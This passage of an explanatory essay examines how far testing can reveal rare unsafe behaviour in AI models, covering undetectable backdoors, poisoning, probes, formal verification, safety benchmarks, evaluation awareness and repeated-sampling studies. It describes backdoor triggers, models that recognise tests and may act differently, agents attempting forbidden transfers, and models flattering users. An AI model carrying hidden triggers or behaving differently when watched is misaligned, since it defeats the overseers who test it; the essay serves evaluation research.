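This works for any model, provided that one-way functions exist. A bank that tests the model only by submitting applications can't tell it from one without a backdoor. The bank might notice the signature check if it reads the weights, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it in this construction.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the famous conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP was still unproved in late November 2026 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related algebraic conjecture that same week, which researchers have regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.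 Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist, because cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases and not only in the worst ones. Still, assuming that they exist is mild by the standards of the field. Without one-way functions, the digital signatures that secure websites and software updates would be breakable.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

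Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that a tester cannot detect even with the complete weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer. The method sets the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights.

A dishonest trainer follows this method except that they draw the random numbers so that they form a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding a vector in that direction to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit and so reverses the model's decision. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A client could therefore check every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model,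 unless the client also controlled the source of randomness.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to this backdoor can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the secret one, which limits the advantage of having the key. They also prove a stronger result for networks with many layers. In their construction, the backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution as weights without a backdoor, so a tester could not reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The trainer knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Such a pattern might make a dangerous input look harmless. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find a comparable pattern in a reasonable time.

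The proof requires the first layer to compress the input strongly, using random weights that training never changes. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. Developers normally train every layer of a language model, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to their models. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to a class of language models by scrambling the program inside the network, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical.

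If detection is impossible, the owner of a model might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse the method of adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's outputs. This disables any backdoor that relies on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and too much noise ruins the model's accuracy. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that ordinary gradient-based training leaves unchanged.

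### Whether ordinary training could produce such a model

All of these proofs use a model designed to defeat the tester. The proofs show that such models can exist, not that they are common. Srivastava lists this among the paper's limitations, along with the assumption that the unsafe model behaves perfectly safely whenever the switch is off. An accidental fault might well cause slightly odd replies to related inputs, which a tester could investigate.

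*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that training on examples can produce a cryptographic trigger. Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, some with the trigger and a bad response and others with neither. If the backdoor works, the model has learned a rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

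Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance with a rule that cryptographers believe nobody can learn efficiently.

The argument does not cover backdoors inserted through the random numbers or written directly into the weights, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that reading the weights does not supply them. A strange code word is very easy to learn from examples but almost impossible to guess without any. For a model trained in the usual way, the main obstacle to finding a backdoor is therefore probably the trigger's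 rarity rather than cryptographic protection.

### What a tester gains from a probe

Srivastava's last theorem is about testers who can look inside the model. They have a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and reports whether the switch is on. The quality of the probe is

g = (share of "on" cases it catches) + (share of "off" cases it correctly passes) − 1.

A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has a quality of 0.8, and one that performs at chance has a quality of 0.

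Even an imperfect probe can show how often the switch is on, because the tester can correct for its errors. Suppose that this 90% probe reports "on" for 18% of deployment inputs. It would report "on" for 10% even if the switch were always off. The estimated share of inputs with the switch on is then

(0.18 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.10.

According to the theorem, a tester can estimate the average loss in deployment to within *r*, with probability at least 1 − *h*, by using

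18 ln(12/h) / (g² r²)

samples from deployment and the same number from the test distribution. For g = 0.8, r = 0.05 and h = 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each. The formula does not contain *e*, so the number of samples stays the same no matter how rarely the trigger appears in tests.

The proof has a gap, though. To estimate the average loss, the tester must know how bad the replies are when the switch is on, and the theorem estimates this from the test samples. If *e* is 0.00001, there is a 54% chance that 62,000 test inputs contain no trigger. The correction for the probe's errors is also wrong here, because the algebra as written gives the loss multiplied by the trigger's frequency instead of the loss itself.

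Estimating how often the switch is on avoids these problems and takes fewer samples. About 1,150 deployment samples are enough to estimate this frequency to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, by the same standard inequality that Srivastava uses.

A tester who can also judge the replies to deployment inputs does not need a probe. The average loss over 738 judged replies is equally precise whether or not anyone understands the model's internals. A probe is most useful when judging is expensive or when the reply does not reveal the failure, as with subtly manipulative advice.

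Both methods require inputs from deployment, which a developer may not have before release. A substitute sample adds error. If 3% of real inputs are of a kind missing from the sample, the estimated loss can be wrong by up to three more percentage points.

The tester also has to know how accurate the probe is. Measuring how many "on" cases it catches requires inputs that turn the switch on, and a tester who has never found the trigger has none. Small errors in estimating the probe's accuracy also matter. If it gives false alarms on 11% of inputs and the tester believes the figure is 10%, a safe model will appear to have its switch on 1.25% of the time. An error of that size would make the estimate worthless for a failure that affects one reply in 10,000.

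### Proving that no input fails

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a network has some property for every input in a given set. The property has to be mathematically precise. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that specifying which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. Robustness is easier to specify. It means that small changes to a picture never change the network's answer.

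Many verifiers replace each input number with a range and calculate the range of every number that follows. If a unit computes a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.1 and 0.5. The verifier continues through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for "dog" is higher than the highest possible score for "cat", no picture within the input ranges can make the network answer "cat".

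The calculated ranges are often too wide because simple range arithmetic ignores that two numbers may depend on the same input. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track some of these connections. If the ranges are still too wide, the verifiers split the problem into cases, such as a unit being active or inactive, and check each case separately. Thirty such splits can produce up to about a billion cases, just as 30 yes/no features do.

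No known method avoids this kind of growth for every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a specified kind of output is NP-complete, even for networks with just one layer. A fast method for all such networks would therefore also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Bollig presents a stronger result for recurrent networks, which read sequences of any length. No algorithm can determine in every case whether such a network accepts any input at all.

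Many particular networks are much easier to check than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which programs try to prove or disprove properties of networks within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A program that Claude Code wrote over two months came second with 3,108. The contest has grown from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 programs in 2026.

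The networks in the 2026 contest were small by the standards of language models, and most of the properties concerned limited sets of inputs:

| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The answer stays the same when certain pixels change slightly, from one pixel to all 150,528 values |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
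| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The turn advice follows set rules for given ranges of five inputs |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variations gets the same answer |
| Safety certificates for control systems (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | The safety conditions hold everywhere in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is far larger than the others and has been a test case since 2022. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations. The vision transformers in the contest have about 1/100,000 as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B, and their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

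The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a very small network then classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proof covers only the small network, and only for lists within set bounds. If the language model turns an unusual wording of the question into a list outside those bounds, the proof does not apply to it.

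A proof that covers only inputs close to known ones can't rule out a trigger elsewhere. For example, proving that 100 photographs keep their labels when the brightness changes slightly does not rule out a sticker that changes the label of any photograph. The contest does include proofs that cover the whole range of possible inputs, but only for networks with few inputs, such as the safety certificates. Some verifiers can handle larger networks with a statistical method called conformal prediction, but their guarantee is then only probabilistic and again depends on the mix of inputs.

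Backdoors also limit verification. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a training method that always produces robust networks, and a backdoor for that method. A verifier that quickly certified the honestly trained networks as robust would either wrongly certify the backdoored ones too or reject them and so reveal the backdoor. If the backdoor is undetectable, no fast and reliable verifier can exist for those networks.

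*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will eventually become feasible for language models with billions of weights. It also notes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical description of the space of tokens and of rewordings that preserve meaning. Without one, a developer can't precisely state, let alone prove, that a model refuses a harmful request in every possible wording.

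## What standard evaluations sample and score

Nobody can yet prove that a language model behaves well on every input, so developers judge it from a sample of replies. Most prompts in safety tests are hostile or at least provocative, so Aurelius' third claim, that such samples cover typical outputs and seldom put the model under stress, is wrong about the prompts. It is closer to the truth about the replies, because testers often take a single reply to each prompt and average the results.

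### Unusual prompts, usual replies

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Most safety benchmarks consist of requests that a model should refuse. Others test agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. The sizes below come from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The last column applies the rule of three, on the generous assumption that the cases are independent random draws.

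| Benchmark | Test cases | Number | Highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 100 | 3.0% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful tasks for agents | 110 | 2.7% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | 313 | 1.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | 440 | 0.7% |
| InjecAgent | Malicious instructions hidden in data that an agent reads | 1,054 | 0.3% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Risky situations for agents | 2,000 | 0.15% |
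| AILuminate (official set) | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 12,000 | 0.025% |

Benchmarks give weaker evidence about any particular kind of harm. SORRY-Bench has only ten requests in each of its 44 categories, and ten safe replies are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. SafetyBench is much larger, with 11,435 items, but they are multiple-choice questions (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). They test whether a model can identify what is unsafe, and a model that can do this may still help a fraudster.

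AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, has 1,000 official prompts for each of 12 hazards. MLCommons keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to them. Half of the imagined users ask for harmful material directly, and the others use a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues left expert attackers and longer conversations for future versions.

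Testers commonly take one reply per prompt, as *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) did when comparing five safety benchmarks on 13 models. A single random reply is usually one the model gives often, so this kind of test samples typical replies to atypical prompts.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures how reliably a single reply shows whether a model responds safely to a prompt. It took 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, with varying random seeds and degrees of randomness, and treated the majority verdict as the truth. A single reply agreed with that verdict 92.5% of the time, and the study recommends sampling at least three. But three replies are enough only for estimating the majority verdict. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 20 tries counts as safe under the majority rule, and three replies would miss the harmful answer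 86% of the time.

### How designers choose the cases

If nobody defined a population of cases or drew from it at random, it is unclear what the bounds in the table refer to.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Only 17.1% of these benchmarks drew any of their cases at random from a defined set, and 7% relied on random sampling alone. At least 27% used convenience sampling, which means using data that was already available. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

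Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, to illustrate how convenience sampling can mislead. The contest forbids calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

Most of those 445 benchmarks measure abilities, and only 8.1% concern alignment. In a 2026 successor, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predefined triggers. Another 33 search for new examples of known risks, for instance by automatically altering prompts. Five cover well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety tests usually neglect, and two look for failures that nobody anticipated. Of all 210, 89% use fixed data, 79% rely mainly on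 pass/fail rates and 68% stop after one exchange. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand, so they describe their counts as indications of trends.

Predefined prompts can still be hard. Collections of jailbreaks, for example, stress-test a model with prompts written to get around its safety training, although developers have had time to train against the known ones.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, of which 165 are only in English. However many prompts those 165 contain, they can't reveal a failure that occurs only when the user writes in another language, such as Welsh.

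### What an average hides

Suppose a model answers 99% of 10,000 test cases correctly. The cases include a group of 200, or 2%, on which it is right only half the time. Since

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%,

the model must be right on all the other cases. All 100 errors fall on the group. A second model that makes errors on 1% of cases of every kind would get the same score, although for people in the group it would be far better.

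Unlike a small test, which can miss a rare failure entirely, the average counts all 100 errors, but it does not show where they occurred. Testing more random cases would make the 99% figure more precise but still would not show this. To measure accuracy within the group to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 384 cases from it, and would have to draw about 19,200 random cases to get them. Selecting cases directly from the group requires only the 384, but the tester must already know that the group exists.

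Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) notes that a single label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in central and peripheral positions. A program can do well on the label as a whole while missing many tumours of one type. The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It looked for these subsets by adding finer labels, searching the errors for patterns, and using a clustering program to group similar images.

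Seven years later the problem remains, partly because hospital records often lack the relevant label. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information most readily available to developers. Clustering can find groups without labels, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why it may miss some failures. These methods usually cluster a network's own activations, and training tends to filter out details that seem irrelevant to the network's task, such as how a machine acquired the image. If such a detail causes the errors, the activations may no longer contain it.

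AILuminate partly avoids the problem by giving a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade. An "Excellent" grade allows at most 0.1% of replies to break the rules, or 12 of the 12,000. If all 12 concerned one hazard, the rate for that hazard would be 1.2%, which would show in its separate grade. Failures concentrated in smaller groups can still be hidden. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions could also grade by type of user and type of trick.

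The other four grades compare a model with a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights. A model earns "Very Good" if it has at most half as many violations as the reference.

An average also depends on how much weight each group gets. Benchmarks often give every hazard the same number of prompts, but users don't. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues therefore multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. With WildChat's shares of 0.05% and 5.93%, the formula gives

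self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011,
sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090.

The exposure is about 800 times as high for sexual content. (The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, which is doubtful. It also leaves out severity, even though one bad reply about self-harm may do far more damage than many explicit stories.

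### Who decides what counts as a failure

Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied how much a safety score depends on the prompts and how much on the scoring method. They paired each prompt set from five benchmarks with each of the five scoring methods, making 25 combinations, and applied every scoring method to the same replies.

The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method classified 97% of the replies to its prompts as unsafe. JailbreakBench's method classified 12% of the same replies as unsafe, and three other methods gave figures between 29% and 45%. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. Neither rule is absurd, but a reader who sees only "unsafe rate" would think they measure the same thing.

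For eight of the 13 models, changing the scoring method moved the score more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread was 15.5 percentage points across scoring methods and 9.9 across prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample was small. The choice of prompts and scoring method mattered least for the safest and least safe models. One model in the middle, adapted for finance, moved across nine of the 13 places in the ranking depending on the combination.

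Li and colleagues found similar disagreement among agent benchmarks. They ran 12 models on four of them and saw no sign that the rankings agreed. Some disagreement is expected, because refusing a harmful request and ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a web page are different skills. A good result on one safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

### Attempts, outcomes and inability

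A test of an agent can record a failure that the score leaves out. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two open models in a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment into smaller ones. They ran each request in three ways: as a chat without tools, with tools and a guard that blocked forbidden transfers, and with tools but no guard.

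Llama 3.1 never broke the rules or recommended doing so in the chats, but it often did when it had tools. It attempted a forbidden transfer on 82% of requests that required some arithmetic, and the reported rate of completed violations was 41%.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that the guard stopped about half of the violations. The numbers don't quite support this, because the completed violations come from the runs without a guard. The factor of two may come from the counting. The paper mentions 50 runs per condition but 100 for this comparison. If the model tried to break the rules in 41 of 50 runs with the guard and 41 of 50 without it, there would be 82 attempts and 41 completed violations in 100 runs, because half of the runs had a guard.

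The argument for counting attempts doesn't depend on that ratio. A perfect guard keeps the rate of completed violations at zero, whether the model never attempts one or tries every time. Counting outcomes may be a reasonable way to judge whether the whole system is safe, but predicting how the model will behave with a weaker guard requires counting attempts.

An agent can also avoid harm because it is incompetent. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 phone apps. In one, a user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen shows a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe". An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also does no harm, but only because it has not dealt with the decision.

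| Agent | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM was harmless in 90.5% of the cases, so a test that counts only unsafe actions would rank it slightly ahead of Gemini. But it took the safe action in only 19.0% of the cases. If its developers made it better at operating a phone, its rate of unsafe actions could well rise.

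The "neither" column probably includes some sensible behaviour, since Tang and colleagues count agents that leave the page in it, and leaving a subscription page may be prudent. Still, agents fell into this column more often when the researchers removed the screen image, as one would expect if the column mostly reflects a lack of ability.

Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused or botched every task would pass them. Another 12 score safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one tests for excessive refusal.

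### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine even a large and well-scored test. Suppose the hidden switch turns on only when the model takes the situation to be real. If the model recognises every test, then *e* in Srivastava's formula is zero and no number of tests will reveal the failure.

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for crimes such as blackmail and attempted murder. Anthropic explained that the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so the company did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real extreme situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite contained many variations of just three scenarios, which may have made it easy to recognise.

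In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, other models test a new model in simulated situations and score the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A score of 6 requires evidence from the model's internals that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice.

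These shares are hard to interpret. A judge looking for signs of awareness might also find some in ordinary conversations, so it would help to measure those the same way. Measures can also conflict. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model mentioned being in a test more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite.

How much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour matters more than how common that awareness is. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

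Models are likely to recognise tests most often when those tests look for the worst failures, because staged blackmail is easier to recognise than a question about a spreadsheet. The effect would be minor if recognition were unrelated to which tests a model would otherwise fail. If such a model recognised 43% of tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, 1,000 tests without a failure would provide roughly as much evidence as 570 unrecognised ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.53%. The real effect is probably larger.

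### How much stress testing there is

Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is now a routine part of evaluation at Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model in July 2026, covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, autonomous influence campaigns and prompt injection (attempts to hijack an agent with instructions hidden in what it reads). It also includes the automated behavioural audit. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has the same parts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) works through headings for Mythos 5.2 that include biological threats, cyberattacks and a report by the outside testing organisation METR. Williams and colleagues remark that evaluations across the industry generally use difficult prompts, which suggests that other developers do much the same.

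So Aurelius' claim does not describe current practice at the leading laboratories. However, a heading in a system card shows only that a test took place, not how much it could detect. Anthropic called its influence-campaign result for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to reveal differences between strong models) and its targets were simulated people.

Public benchmarks for agents cover less. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues reviewed, only six test for the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, and only five use realistic software environments or live websites. Li and colleagues found almost no testing of robustness, which includes whether an agent that behaves safely in one situation also does so in an equivalent one. That may be the most serious omission for detecting failures with unusual triggers.

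A hospital choosing between two models needs to know how often each will be wrong about ordinary patients, which a stress test can't measure. Yu, Carroll and Bentley say that their violation rates are higher than one would normally see in routine use, because they designed the requests to cause trouble. Tests of typical cases, such as samples of real conversations, are better suited to estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use.

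Incentives may limit stress testing, but this is harder to establish. Time is plausibly one factor. Li and colleagues report that ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the agent's tools, takes about 15 minutes where a real test environment takes about eight hours. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues suggest that simple scores persist partly because they suit several audiences at once. MLCommons hides its prompts, which shows that it expects some developers to train their models for the test. But these reviews cover how people design benchmarks, not what developers spend on testing or which tests they drop before a release. They are consistent with weak incentives for stress testing but don't show that incentives limit it.

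## Experiments that put the same prompt to a model thousands of times

One refusal doesn't show that a model would refuse the same request every time. Angell and colleagues tested five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose test was mentioned earlier, on 313 harmful requests that contained none of the tricks people use to get around safety training. For each request, they compared a model's most probable reply with 10,000 random ones, or about 3.1 million random replies per model.

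A small language model scored each reply from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, on how much it would help someone carry out the request. Replies that scored 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one most probable reply | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
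| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Both columns give percentages of requests. A request counts in the right-hand column if at least one of its 10,000 replies was harmful, so a person who asked only once would still get a refusal in most cases. The columns also differ in how the model picks its tokens, so some of the gap might appear even with a single random reply. But repetition clearly matters, because the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more replies.

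The models also changed rank. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got only a few replies, but more after 1,000 replies. This happens when one model's failures are concentrated in fewer requests and the other's are spread thinly over many. Qwen may therefore be riskier when users ask once, and Llama when they keep trying.

### How many of the harmful replies are the judge's mistakes

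A judge that seldom errs could produce similar numbers from a model that always refuses. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 safe replies is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%,

which is almost exactly Qwen's result.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes but report no error rate for theirs. Their main safeguard is the cut-off of 0.75, which excludes replies that the judge rates as only partly helpful.

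The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much false alarms could have inflated the other models' figures. Even if every flagged reply from Olmo was a false alarm, the judge erred on only about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's safe replies. At that error rate, at least 68% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B would still have a truly harmful reply, but the figure for Phi-4 could fall from 27% to 11%. The finding is therefore much more secure for Llama than for the two safest models. This calculation assumes that the judge errs equally often on every model's safe replies, but it might misread long refusals that discuss the topic more often than one-line refusals.

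A tester can correct for an imperfect judge in the same way as for an imperfect probe. If the judge catches a share *c* of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then

measured rate = f + (c − f) × true rate.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to adjust the failure rate above which a model fails a test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it to correct the measured rate. When failures are rare, most of the measured rate comes from *f*, the share of safe replies that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but flags 1 safe reply in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000, or 11 times the true rate.

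A tester has to know *f* to apply the correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of replies labelled by people with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. For a failure this rare, however, people would have to label about 380,000 safe replies to measure an *f* of 1 in 1,000 to within 1 in 10,000.

People would have far less to read if they checked only the replies that the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 11 replies out of 10,000, of which one is likely to be harmful. To confirm the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, they would need to confirm one harmful reply for each of about 230 requests. Checking the flagged replies would remove the false alarms but would not reveal harmful replies that the judge missed.

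### Stress tests with 20 to 100 replies per prompt

False alarms at these rates hardly matter when failures are common. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) looked for more frequent failures with accelerated prompt stress testing, the method that produced the failure rates for Gemma and GPT-OSS given earlier. The name comes from reliability engineering, where testers strain a product to make its faults appear sooner. Broadwater strained the models by repeating prompts and raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

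In a calibration run with 100 replies per prompt at each temperature, Gemma failed in about 5.5% of replies at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so it should give nearly the same reply each time. Some of the 5.5% may therefore come from prompts on which Gemma fails every time.

The main experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma on about 225 prompts, five for each risk category. With three replies per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then drew 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In these larger samples, the failure rates of models that had scored similarly in the three-reply test differed by up to a factor of two, and the models' ranking changed.

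Broadwater's conclusion that small samples systematically underestimate the risk holds for the number of prompts that ever fail, which can only grow with more replies. Small samples don't underestimate the average failure rate, because three random replies per prompt give the same rate on average as 100, only less precisely. The change in ranking is also hard to interpret, since the two tests used different scoring rules and partly different temperatures.

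If a model gives 100 clean replies to a prompt, its failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. After only 20 clean replies, it could be as high as about 14%. Tests of this size can find unstable refusals, but they would miss most failures of the kind that Angell and colleagues found only after thousands of replies.

### Importance sampling

Drawing millions of replies takes a lot of computation, so several groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur from fewer replies. Importance sampling draws replies from another version of the model, in which the failure is common, and then corrects for the difference between the two versions.

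Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully with probability 0.0001, and a less safe variant does so with probability 0.2. Each reply from the variant gets a weight:

weight = probability of this reply under the original model / probability under the variant.

If the harmful replies have an average weight of 0.0005, then

0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001,

which is the original model's failure probability. The tester does not need to know this number beforehand. In 1,000 replies from the variant, about 200 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would contain no harmful reply about 90% of the time.

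If all 200 weights were equal, the estimate would typically be off by about 6%, and ordinary sampling would need 2.5 million replies to be as accurate. In practice the weights vary, so the method reduces the number of replies needed by much less. A single harmful reply with a weight of 0.05 would count as much as 100 average ones, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether the sample included it.

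Long replies make this worse because the weight of a reply is a product over all its tokens. If the variant makes each token of a harmful reply 5% more likely, a 200-token reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The variant must therefore be unsafe enough to fail often but otherwise write as much like the original as possible.

Angell and colleagues make their variants by changing the model's activations. They feed the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in latent space associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. To keep the variant close to the original, they can also blend the two models' token probabilities, or use the variant for only the first few tokens and let the original finish the reply. They tune these settings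 on 10% of the requests.

Importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 replies per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 can be enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or made up facts in reply to innocent but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

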